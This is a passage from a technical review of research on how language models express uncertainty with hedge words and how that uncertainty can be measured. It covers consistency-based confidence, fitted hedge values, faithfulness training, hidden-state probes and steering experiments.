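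To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question 20 more times. Another model judged whether each new answer agreed with the sentence. If *x*ₖ is 0 for an answer that agrees, 1 for one that contradicts the sentence and .5 for an unclear case, then

$$\text{confidence}=1-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}x_k$$

With 14 answers that agree, 4 that contradict and 2 unclear ones, the confidence is 1 − 5/20 = .75. This measures how consistently the model answers, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, yet all its other answers agreed with the sentence.

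Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence over all the sentences with a given hedge word, leaving out words that appeared fewer than ten times. The result is the mean of the word's usage distribution. They treated the absence of a hedge as one more "word" and calculated seven measures of how stable and distinct these means are:

| Measure | How it works | Median of 13 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
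| Error within a dataset | average gap between a word's mean confidence and the confidence of new sentences with that word | .11 | .08 to .16 |
| Error across datasets | the same gap, with the mean taken from another dataset | .21 | .12 to .29 |
| Variation across datasets | standard deviation of one word's means on different datasets, divided by their average | .22 | .11 to .40 |
| Variation between words | standard deviation of different words' means on one dataset, divided by their average | .20 | .08 to .29 |
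| Agreement on order | rank correlation between the words' means on two datasets | .77 | .32 to .90 |
| Link to accuracy | correlation between a word's means and the model's accuracy on each dataset | .61 | .07 to .70 |
| Link to faithfulness | correlation between a word's means and how well the model's wording matches its confidence on each dataset, as people would understand the wording | −.11 | −.66 to .68 |

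A hedge word's mean confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences in the same dataset fairly well. Using a mean from another dataset roughly doubled the typical error. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had similarly found that hedge words gave a stable indication of a model's accuracy only when the type of question stayed the same.

The agreement on order depends heavily on the sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models and the median dropped from .77 to .39. Models are therefore fairly consistent in having higher confidence in unhedged sentences than in hedged ones, but much less consistent in how they order the hedge words. Near-ties may explain part of the drop. The means for "probably" and "likely" in Qwen3-32B's answers never differed by more than .05, so a small random change could reverse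 their order.

### One word, different levels of confidence

Qwen3-32B's average confidence varies a lot between datasets. SimpleQA has difficult factual questions, PopQA has questions about people and works that are often obscure, HaluEval has questions about whether an answer contains invented material, and SciQ has science exam questions.

| | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
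| Probably | .58 | .66 | .67 | .96 |
| Likely | .57 | .63 | .66 | .96 |
| Might | .61 | .55 | .46 | .86 |
| Possibly | .50 | .50 | .24 | .86 |

The model's average confidence in sentences with "likely" was .57 on SimpleQA and .96 on SciQ. Its confidence was also higher for "possibly" sentences on SciQ than for "likely" sentences on SimpleQA.

Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't apply their own scale consistently. The result is discouraging for a reader, because the same word from the same model can come with very different levels of confidence. But it doesn't show that the model changed its rule for choosing words. Bayes' theorem implies that, under a fixed rule, the average confidence behind a word is higher on questions that are easier for the model. In the extreme case, if a model wrote "likely" equally often at every level of confidence, the average confidence behind "likely" would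 equal the model's average confidence on the whole dataset. The correlation between the words' mean confidence and accuracy is what we would expect if easier datasets raise the confidence behind every word.

The same problem affects the variation between words. Liu and Cohan argue that the low variation doesn't come from a narrow range of confidence, since most datasets produced values from about 0 to 1. But a dataset can have that range even if the model is nearly certain of 95% of its sentences. Most words would then have means close to 1, even if the model chose them sensibly for the other 5%.

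A researcher could separate the model's rule for choosing words from the effect of the questions by grouping the sentences by confidence and comparing how often the model chose "likely" in each group. If it used the word for a tenth of sentences with a confidence between .8 and .9 on both SimpleQA and SciQ, and the other groups matched too, the rule would be the same despite the different averages. The existing answers would be enough for this analysis.

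The instruction to hedge affects the results too. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined models that had received no such instruction and found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging carried some information about whether an answer was right, but not much. The AUROC, a common measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a value of .5 is no better than guessing. The models' wording, sorted into three levels of certainty, reached .56.

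Asking a model to hedge can make its wording a better guide to whether its answers are correct. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to turn the wording of an answer into a confidence score. When they told GPT-5 mini to hedge if it was uncertain, the AUROC of these scores rose from .76 to .81 on SimpleQA and from .57 to .67 on PopQA. A model's rule for choosing words therefore depends on its instructions, so a rule measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

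### Fitting numbers to correct answers

Duan and colleagues used a method called VOCAL to fit numbers to each model's hedge words. These numbers reflect the correctness of the answers, not the model's confidence. The researchers gave the models a list of hedge phrases and required them to use some in their answers. They then fitted the numbers on 300 questions from each dataset and tested them on 1,000 others.

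Many answers contained several phrases. VOCAL gives such an answer the average of its phrases' numbers, which is also how Duan and colleagues applied their table of human averages. To stabilise the numbers for rare phrases, the method adds a penalty for differences between phrases that look similar:

$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,(c_i-c_j)^2$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the number for phrase *i*, *W*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of two phrases and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty.

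VOCAL predicted correctness better than the human table. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the AUROC from .41 to about .6. The .41 means that, by human standards, GPT-4o's wording sounded slightly surer when it was wrong than when it was right. On SciQ, VOCAL reached .70 for GPT-4o, compared with .65 for a method based on the token probabilities of the answer. On a harder set of mathematics problems, VOCAL reached .72 for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with .57 for the token-probability method. Numbers fitted to one model's answers also worked reasonably well for other models on SciQ, with AUROCs from .60 to .72.

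The fitted numbers themselves look strange. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on SciQ:

| Phrase | VOCAL | Human table |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | .920 |
| I think | .710 | .630 |
| Almost certain | .677 | .920 |
| Very likely | .355 | .853 |
| Likely | .000 | .655 |

Duan and colleagues assume that these numbers are the words' meanings. On that assumption, the zero for "likely" would mean that the word stands for impossibility. But the models that Petridis and colleagues asked directly, including GPT-4o, all put "likely" above "even chance". The zero could have several other, more ordinary explanations.

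One possible explanation is that some phrases were rare. If a phrase appears in only one training answer, the fit pushes its number towards 0 if that answer is wrong and towards 1 if it is right. GPT-3.5's values on medical exam questions fit this pattern: "highly probable" got 1.000 and "highly likely" got .008. "Not completely confident" got .003 on the same questions but .760 on SciQ. A real difference in meaning probably wouldn't separate two near-synonyms so completely, or change so much between sets of questions.

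Averaging within an answer can also produce a zero, even for a common phrase. Suppose answers with only "I think" are right 90% of the time and answers with both "I think" and "likely" are right 45% of the time. If the many answers with only "I think" fix its number at .9, the number *c* for "likely" has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.9+c}{2}=0.45$$

so *c* is 0, although nearly half the answers containing "likely" are right. The number measures what the word adds to the average, given the words around it. It equals the word's hit rate only if the word usually appears alone.

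The penalty for differences is unlikely to correct such errors, because it measures similarity by shared runs of three units of text. Single words can share runs only if the units are characters. In that case, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct runs, a similarity of .67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The penalty would therefore pull a rare word's number towards that of its opposite.

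A word's fitted number also depends on which questions the model uses it for. Easy questions raise the number, and GPT-4o could have lowered the number for "likely" by using the word only for the hardest SciQ questions. The model could also have been overconfident on those questions. VOCAL uses only the words and whether the answers were right, so it can't distinguish these cases from a difference in meaning.

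Every value in the GPT-4o table is a multiple of 1/31, and eight phrases, including "very likely", "can" and "because", share the value .355 (11/31). GPT-3.5's values on SciQ are all multiples of 1/25. Separate fits to different groups of answers would rarely produce such exact ties, so rescaling or ranking may have affected the published numbers. The list also seems to include phrases that aren't hedges, such as "because".

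VOCAL's fitted numbers don't measure the probability GPT-4o attaches to "likely". VOCAL can still be useful for predicting mistakes, since a word can be a warning sign whatever it means.

### Training a model to match words to confidence

A developer can teach a model a rule for choosing hedge words instead of discovering the one it already uses. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. For each training question, they sampled ten answers and estimated the model's confidence in each from how many of the others didn't contradict it. They then matched this confidence to a hedge word, using a table based on the human averages collected by Vogel and colleagues. For example, "possible" covered confidence from .4 to .55, "likely" from .55 to .7, "very likely" from .8 to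 .9 and "certain" anything above .9. They used another model to add the hedge to the answer, then trained the original model on these hedged versions of its own answers.

To measure the result, they used a score called faithfulness. If *D* is how certain an answer sounds and *C* is the model's confidence in it, the answer's faithfulness is

$$F=1-|D-C|$$

They averaged this within each of ten confidence bands and then across the bands, so each band counted equally. A model that always sounds completely certain gets about .5, because *F* then equals *C*.

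On questions from PopQA, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B was .52 before training, .58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and .78 after training. The improvement held on two sets of questions not used in training, with scores of .76 and .77. The share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the untrained model under the same prompt, and the range of answers stayed much the same. The training therefore changed how the model described its answers much more than which answers it gave. It can't correct a model that is confidently wrong, because the confidence comes from the model's own answers.

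A table of human averages can still produce odd sentences. The table used "impossible" for probabilities up to .1, but a person whose best guess has an 8% chance of being right would hardly call it impossible. About a third of the trained model's answers on PopQA carried that hedge, and another fifth carried "almost impossible", the hedge for the next band. The table relied on the human average of about 7% for "impossible", which stray answers have probably inflated.

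Eikema and colleagues also replaced every phrase on the list, for example changing "possible" to "maybe" and "quite likely" to "good chance". Faithfulness was .80, slightly higher than with the original list, so the model could learn more than one set of words for the same levels of confidence. But they gave examples from the new list to the judge rating how certain the answers sounded, so the score doesn't show that readers would understand both lists equally well.

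The training shows that a developer can teach a model a rule for using hedge words, but not whether the probabilities the model gives for those words change too.

### Do readers misjudge the model's confidence?

Petridis and colleagues warn that readers will underestimate the probabilities behind a model's hedges. Their warning depends on the model using the same scale to choose hedge words as it uses to interpret them, and nobody has shown that it does.

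The round-trip test gives the premise some support. When the best models turn a number into a word and the word back into a number, the two numbers are usually similar. But a model's own estimate of a risk may not influence its word choice the way a number in the prompt does.

Even a model that used one scale for both tasks would not necessarily mislead readers in the predicted direction. For example, a model might write "unlikely" equally often for risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and give the middle of that range, 25%, as the word's meaning. If the four risks are equally common in its answers, the average risk it describes as "unlikely" is 25%. If 70% of the answers involve a 10% risk and the rest are split evenly among the other three, the average is 16%. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% would underestimate the model's average in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

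Liu and Cohan's results for Qwen3-32B provide a more realistic test. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70%, as people typically do, would underestimate the model's average confidence by 26 points on SciQ and overestimate it by 13 points on SimpleQA. No single number that the model reports for "likely" could predict both errors when compared with the reader's 70%.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's hedging can have little to do with its knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small models trained only to continue text, not to chat. None expressed significantly more uncertainty about questions outside their training material than about familiar ones. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedges are rare, expressed uncertainty in less than 1% of their answers, even when they invented facts. This is weak evidence about today's chat models, which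 are far larger and receive much more training, and the tests used at most 30 questions per model. The results do show that a model can learn a style of hedging from its training text without learning to match the hedges to its own uncertainty.

Most of the evidence on how models use hedge words comes from factual questions, where the hedge describes the model's confidence in its own answer. "Side effects are unlikely" describes the chance of an event instead. Asking a model the same question 20 times wouldn't measure that chance, because a model that estimates the risk at 20% may answer "unlikely" every time, and the consistent replies would give a confidence of 1. A researcher could instead ask the model whether the side effect is more or less probable than drawing a red marble from an urn with 20 red marbles out of 100. Varying the number of red marbles would reveal the model's estimate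 without using a hedge word.

With such an estimate for each event, the researcher could test the premise directly. In separate conversations, the model would describe each event in words and rate how well each word fits each probability. If it uses one scale for both tasks, it should choose "unlikely" mainly for events whose estimated probability it rated as a good fit for the word, whether the events are medical risks or sports results.

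Eikema and colleagues' training suggests a further experiment. A researcher could train a model to write "maybe" only when its confidence is between 60% and 70%, without mentioning those numbers in the training text, and then ask it what probability "maybe" means. If its answer moved from about 50% towards 65%, the way it uses the word would be linked to the meaning it reports, at least in that model. If the answer stayed at 50%, the model would be reporting a lower probability for "maybe" than the confidence it has when it uses the word. No study appears to have tried this.

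## Reading the probability of a word from hidden states

Stated numbers, choices between phrases and hedged answers are text that a model writes, so rounding, the order of the options or the wording of the prompt can affect them. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can also examine what the model computes when it reads "likely", before it writes anything. Distances between hidden states can show which words a model treats as similar, but not which probability each word stands for. To estimate that probability, the researcher trains a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from hidden states.

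No study appears to have fitted a probe to the meanings of hedge words. Despite its title, *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* compared the scores that models gave to whole sentences and did not examine hidden states. But researchers have probed for many other properties, and their mistakes and remedies show how to probe for the meanings of hedge words.

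### Fitting a probe

The researcher puts each hedge word into the same few hundred neutral sentences, such as "It is ___ that the parcel will arrive on Monday", and records the hidden state at the full stop, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$\hat p=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h+b$$

If *y*ᵢ is the target probability for word *i*, and **h**ᵢₛ is the hidden state for that word in sentence *s*, the fitting procedure chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

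$$\sum_{i,s}\left(y_i-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf h_{is}-b\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2$$

The last term is a penalty on large weights, and *λ* sets its strength.

The targets could come from surveys of people. The table that Duan and colleagues compiled gives .920 for "almost certain", .198 for "unlikely" and .080 for "almost impossible". Some entries are much more reliable than others, since "unlikely" is based on 1,752 ratings and "nearly certain" on 27. The targets could also be the numbers the model generates when asked what probability each word conveys. The choice matters most for "possible", where people's and models' averages differ most.

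The best layer to use isn't obvious. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025) scored the layers of four small models for their sensitivity to words such as "must", "might" and "could". In Llama-3.2-1B the score rose from 2.67 at layer 0 to 31.96 at layer 15. But in many models hidden-state values also grow in size from layer to layer, which can inflate a score that doesn't correct for it. A layer could also respond strongly to "might" without encoding the probability the word conveys.

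### Why a perfect fit proves little

Each hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights and a constant with which to match the target probabilities of 20 hedge words. If the researcher averages the hidden states for each word, some set of weights will almost always reproduce all 20 targets exactly, much as a straight line can pass through any two points. The probe would fit equally well if the target were 3% for "likely" and 88% for "impossible".

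*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had this problem with numbers. Its probe had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 values to predict, and it explained all of the variation at every layer, so the fit could not be used to choose a layer.

Adding sentences doesn't help much. Twenty words in 200 sentences give 4,000 hidden states, but still only 20 different targets. If the researcher trains the probe on 160 of the sentences and tests it on the other 40, every word appears in both sets. The probe then only has to recognise the word and return its target. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the targets among the words, so that "likely" might be assigned 3%, and fit the probe again. If it does equally well on the shuffled targets, it was recognising words.

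The remedy is to hold out whole words. The researcher trains on 19 words, predicts the twentieth, and repeats this for each word. Chance performance on this test is slightly worse than zero. A probe that finds nothing useful can do no better than guess the average of the 19 training words, and that average is a little lower whenever the missing word is a high one. The share of variation explained is then

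$$R^2=1-\left(\tfrac{20}{19}\right)^2\approx-.11$$

and the correlation between predictions and targets is −1. The researcher should therefore compare the real result with the results of many shuffles instead of with zero.

The training set has to exclude phrases related to the test phrase. If "very likely" is the test phrase but "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" remain in the training set, the probe may be able to predict its probability from the effect of "very" on the other phrases.

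### Training on numbers

A stricter test is to train the probe on phrases such as "a 70% chance", with no hedge words, and then apply it to "likely". This provides more training targets, since there are 99 whole percentages between 0 and 100. It also gives a percentage for "likely" that doesn't depend on any survey.

A probe trained to read probability from hidden states might only be reading the size of a numeral. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fitted linear probes to hidden states from Mistral-7B to predict the size of numbers on a logarithmic scale. The probes explained over 99.8% of the variation in a test set that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, and 51% for numbers in scientific papers. A probe that reads only numeral size could score almost perfectly on phrases like "a 70% chance" but fail on "likely", which contains no numeral.

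To prevent this, the training set should include phrases in which the same numerals stand for different probabilities. For example, "odds of 3 to 1 in favour" means 75%, while "odds of 3 to 1 against" means 25%. The researcher can also leave one format, such as "seven times out of ten", out of training and check that the probe reads it correctly before trying hedge words.

Success would be good evidence that the model represents words and percentages on a shared scale. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model could use different directions to represent the probabilities of "likely" and "70%".

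### Word frequency and negation

Many words for low probabilities contain a negation, such as "unlikely", "improbable" and "not certain". Suppose ten words without a negation have targets that average 75%, ten with one have targets that average 20%, and the standard deviation within each group is 12 points. The group averages lie 27.5 points on either side of the overall mean, so a probe that detected only negation would explain

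$$\frac{27.5^2}{27.5^2+12^2}\approx 84\%$$

of the variation. It would also pass the test on held-out words, as "improbable" would look like the other negative words.

The researcher can check whether the probe also orders the words correctly within each group, for example by placing "almost certain" above "likely". Phrases that break the pattern also help, such as "not unlikely", which has two negations but a fairly high probability, and "a slight chance", which has no negation but a low probability.

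Frequency causes a similar problem, because "likely" is far more common in ordinary text than "improbable". *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a way to deal with this kind of problem in probes for grammar. Models generally give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, so a grammar probe might be detecting how probable a sentence is. The study therefore retrained its probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on sentence probability should fail on new sentences after this training. For hedge words, a researcher would train on rare phrases for high probabilities and common phrases for low ones, then test on phrases with the opposite pattern.

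Another control, adapted from one in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, replaces each hedge word with an unrelated word that is about equally common and assigns it the hedge word's target. If a probe can predict these meaningless targets for held-out words, it is probably using word frequency.

### From a number to a distribution

Applying a probe to "likely" in 200 sentences gives a distribution of 200 estimates, whose spread comes from differences between the sentences and from the probe's errors. The researcher can estimate the errors by applying the probe to "a 70% chance" in the same sentences, where the correct answer is always 70%. If the standard deviation is 15 points for "likely" and 12 for "a 70% chance", and the errors are similar for both, differences between the sentences account for a standard deviation of about √(15² − 12²) = 9 points. This figure doesn't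 measure vagueness, since the probe could return 72 in every sentence even if the model treated "likely" as compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

A probe can also predict a whole distribution by giving a probability for each of several bins, such as 0% to 10% and 10% to 20%. Hidden states can encode a full distribution. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), six models read long strings of letters from artificial processes that switched between several concealed conditions. An ideal observer of the letters would assign a probability to each condition at every point. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' hidden states, explaining 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer when tested on positions left out of the fitting. Probes trained on shuffled or random probabilities did very poorly.

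Balcells and colleagues could calculate the correct distribution at every point. Nobody can do that for "likely", so the meaning of the spread of the probe's output depends on the training targets. If the targets are people's survey answers, the probe predicts how much people disagree. If the targets are exact percentages, each in a single bin, the output for "likely" may be broad because the word is vague or because its hidden state is unlike any in the training set. One check is to run the probe on an unrelated word. If "It is nice that the parcel will arrive on Monday" gives an equally broad distribution, we can infer little about "likely" from the breadth.

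To measure vagueness, the researcher could train the probe on phrases whose meanings have the same centre but different widths, such as "exactly a 70% chance" and "a 60% to 80% chance".

### Three quantities inside the model

A probe that passes all these tests might still predict the wrong thing. The probability a hedge word stands for is easy to confuse with the model's own confidence in a claim, or with its tendency to word its answers hesitantly. These often go together in ordinary text, but they can come apart:

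| Situation | Probability the hedge word stands for | Model's confidence in the claim | Hesitancy of the model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads that Maria thinks it unlikely that Mercury is the nearest planet to the sun | low | high | none, as it has written nothing |
| The model guesses the birthplace of an obscure poet and states it as a fact | no hedge word | low | low |
| Told to sound tentative, the model writes that Paris may be the capital of France | middling | high | high |

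A researcher can separate the three quantities by varying them independently. The text given to the model would contain "likely" or "unlikely", the claim would be true or false, and the instructions would ask for a blunt or a tentative reply. If all eight combinations are equally common, a probe for one quantity can't succeed by detecting another.

Most research on hidden states and uncertainty concerns the model's confidence or its wording. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that even these two lie in different directions in the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction that best predicted whether an answer would be right was almost at right angles to the one that best predicted the model's stated confidence.

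### A direction for hesitant answers

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for the source of hesitant wording. They define an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". They used another language model to score the answers' verbal uncertainty.

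They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters general-knowledge questions and selected those with the most and the least hesitant answers. They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of each question and took the difference between the two groups:

$$\mathbf r=\text{mean}(\mathbf h\mid\text{hesitant})-\text{mean}(\mathbf h\mid\text{assertive})$$

The two groups separated clearly from the middle layers onwards. The directions from three sets of questions were very similar. Adding the direction to the hidden states as the model wrote its answer made the answer more hesitant, and subtracting it made the answer more assertive.

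Ji and colleagues also asked each model the same question repeatedly and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. The correlation between this variation and verbal uncertainty averaged only .28 to .34 for the three models, so confidently worded answers often changed when the question was repeated. Ji and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident wrong answers from 32.4% to 22.3% on average by adding the direction when an answer varied more than its wording suggested.

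Most of this improvement came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Wrong answers, hedged or not, fell from 32.4% to 25.7%, a drop about two-thirds as large as the drop in confident wrong answers. The direction seems to affect whether the model says "I don't know" at least as much as whether it says "probably".

The real direction reduced confident wrong answers much more than random directions did on PopQA, whose questions are often obscure, but only slightly more on the easier TriviaQA. On PopQA, confident wrong answers fell from 33.7% to 21.6% with the real direction and to 28.8% with random ones. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 19.0% with the real direction and to 20.1% with random ones, so random directions achieved about three-quarters of the effect.

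This direction can't give the probability the model attaches to "likely", because Ji and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had read or written a hedge word. The direction may also reflect how obscure the question is, since obscure questions tend to get hesitant answers.

### Features behind "might" and "could"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, come closer to studying individual hedge words. They gave Qwen3-4B the stories from Li and colleagues about an object in one of three boxes, but had the model write its own answers. The model should say that the object "is" in a box if the story rules out the other two, and that it "might" be there if the story rules out only one. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of the uncertain stories when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could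 reply "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

To find the cause, they used transcoders, which break down the computation in a layer into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and also pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" rather than "is" or "did". They then changed the activity of the top 20:

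- In 34 stories where the model had wrongly sounded certain, multiplying the features by 1.5 corrected 23 answers, and multiplying them by 2.5 corrected 32.
- In stories where the model had correctly expressed uncertainty, suppressing the features reduced its accuracy from 99% to 0%, while suppressing random features had no such effect.
- When the model could say "I don't know", tripling the features corrected 30 of 82 wrong answers.
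- When the model rated its confidence, tripling the features corrected 1 of 241 wrong answers.

Suppressing the corresponding features for certainty had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default, and that a small group of features overrides this when the text calls for uncertainty.

The effect on "might" is partly due to the researchers choosing features that push the model towards that word. The effect on "I don't know" is better evidence of a more general effect. In the cases the model got wrong, it gave a rating of 5 an average probability of .95, which left the features little chance of changing the rating. The result is still a warning for anyone who hopes to measure hedge words with numbers, because a change that controls the model's words may hardly affect the numbers it states.

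Mazzaccara and colleagues then tested the same features on 70 probable and 70 improbable events, with questions such as "Could someone chop a carrot using a sword?" They clamped the features, holding them fixed at one to five times their level in the stories, and another model rated how certain the answers sounded. For probable events, some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", and stronger clamping made no further difference. For improbable events, the answers became steadily less certain as the clamping increased. The answer about the carrot changed from "it's certainly possible" to a description of the idea as unusual and impractical.

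In the carrot example, the new answer contains a different judgement about the event as well as hesitant wording. The features may affect how plausible the model rates an event, or the model may express doubt more readily about events that are already odd. The experiments covered one small model and did not measure the probability it attaches to "might".

### Probable, improbable and impossible events

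The events came from *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models distinguish between degrees of possibility. It used four categories: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because "yesterday" isn't the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

For each pair of categories, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or phrase, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's hidden state lay further along this average direction. They chose the layer by cross-validation on one dataset and tested the directions on three others. One included biological impossibilities, such as a person born with wings, and another had pairs such as "The teacher bought the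 laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

One of those included biological impossibilities, such as a person born with wings, and another had pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability of the sentence, and often much better. They also did better than random directions. Results for smaller models were mixed.

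Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions to predict how people would sort the events. For each event, they fitted a regression to all the other events and predicted the share of people who would choose each category. This is a probe that predicts a distribution over bins, and its targets reflect disagreement between people. The table gives the share who considered an event possible, along with two predictions based on Gemma-2-9B:

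| Someone is about to stay awake for | People | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.00 | .94 | .59 |
| 5 days | .53 | .67 | .63 |
| 5 years | .05 | .25 | .60 |

The directions capture much of the change from hours to years, which sentence probability does not capture at all. An event's position along the direction from improbable to probable also correlates strongly with people's ratings of how likely it is.

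In a preliminary test, Lepori and colleagues added the directions to two models as they completed 30 sentences. For "Someone fixed the car with a", the improbable direction produced "rubber band", the impossible one "broken mirror" and the inconceivable one "smile". The completions also became less probable under the unchanged model in that order. The test compared the directions only with no change, so some of this drop in probability may come from disturbing the model. A few completions were also garbled.

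These directions concern the plausibility of events, and the sentences contained no hedge words. A researcher could extend the experiment with sentences such as "It is unlikely that someone will chill a drink with ice". If "unlikely" moves the hidden state towards the improbable side, the model may use one scale for hedges and events; otherwise, the direction reflects only the plausibility of the event itself.

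### Changing the hidden state

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and rate its confidence using phrases such as "almost certain". Probes could predict the rating from hidden states at many points in the text. But changing the hidden state affected the rating at only some of those points, such as the line break just after the answer. When they replaced the hidden state there with one from a question the model was unsure about, the model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

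For hedge words, the researcher would change the hidden state while the model reads "likely", then ask what probability the word stands for. A linear probe predicts the size of the effect. Adding

$$\frac{10}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w$$

to the hidden state raises the probe's prediction by exactly 10 points, so the number the model states should rise from 70 to about 80.

The researcher could also replace only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with the corresponding part for "unlikely":

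$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h_{\text{likely}}+\frac{\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf h_{\text{unlikely}}-\mathbf h_{\text{likely}})}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert^2}\,\mathbf w$$

If the model normally gives 70 for "likely" and 20 for "unlikely", the answer should fall to 20. If it falls only to 60, the direction accounts for a fifth of the difference, and the model must also get the word's probability from elsewhere. Replacing the whole hidden state would be less informative, because the model might then treat the word as "unlikely".

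The size of the change to the hidden state affects the results. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. With the usual settings, larger models seemed easier to steer, but the pattern disappeared once they corrected the measurements. The same nominal change had ranged from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length across models. The effect also peaked at low to moderate strengths, then declined as the output deteriorated. Wu and colleagues recommend stating the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length, choosing the layer and strength on one set of items and testing them on another, and checking that an opposing direction reverses the effect and random directions don't produce it.

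Miao and Ungar changed models' hidden states while the models stated their confidence in answering mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence rose steadily from 18.2% to 85.8% as the change went from most negative to most positive. Even a smooth effect like this can mislead, because a direction that simply made the model write larger numbers could produce the same result.

No study appears to have run this kind of test on the meaning of a hedge word. Such a test could use a reversed scale, where higher numbers mean less likely, to check whether the direction represents the probability of "likely" or only makes numbers larger. If it represents the probability, the change that raises the answer from 70 to 80 on the ordinary scale should lower it from 30 to 20 on the reversed one. If it only makes numbers larger, the answer should rise on both scales.

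## Whether answers and hidden states agree

A model's answer might put "likely" at 75% while a probe of its hidden states gives 60%. No study appears to have compared answers with hidden states for hedge words, but researchers have done so for quantities such as numbers and distances, and for models' confidence in their own answers. Their work shows that such comparisons can easily overstate or understate agreement.

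### Four levels of agreement

Two measures of the same hedge words can agree on:

- the order of the words
- their central values, such as 70% for "likely"
- their spread, with the same words covering a wide or a narrow range
- their changes from sentence to sentence, so that a sentence that raises one measure's number for "possible" also raises the other's

An invented example shows two measures that agree on the order and little else:

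| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 20 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Probe | 35 | 48 | 57 | 64 | 70 |

The correlation between the two rows is .999, yet they differ by 15 points on average and by 25 for "almost certain". A correlation ignores differences in average level and in scale. The concordance correlation takes both into account:

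$$\rho_c=\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *s*ₓᵧ is the covariance of the two measures, and the other terms are their variances and means. The formula gives .69 for the table, which better reflects how far apart the central values are.

Spreads are harder to compare, because the spread of repeated answers depends on the sampling temperature and the spread of a probe's output includes the probe's errors. A researcher can instead check whether both measures give the same order when the words are ranked from widest to narrowest spread, for instance with "possible" near the top and "even chance" near the bottom.

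To compare the changes from sentence to sentence, the researcher first subtracts each word's average:

$$r_{\text{sentence}}=\operatorname{corr}\left(x_{ws}-\bar x_w,\ y_{ws}-\bar y_w\right)$$

where *x*ᵥᵥₛ and *y*ᵥᵥₛ are the two measures for word *w* in sentence *s*. Without this step, differences between words hide everything else. Suppose two measures give identical averages for every word, with a standard deviation of 25 points across words, and each also varies by 5 points from sentence to sentence, independently of the other. The correlation over all the answers is 625/650, or .96, although the two measures have nothing in common in how they respond to sentences.

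### Why a high correlation is easy to get

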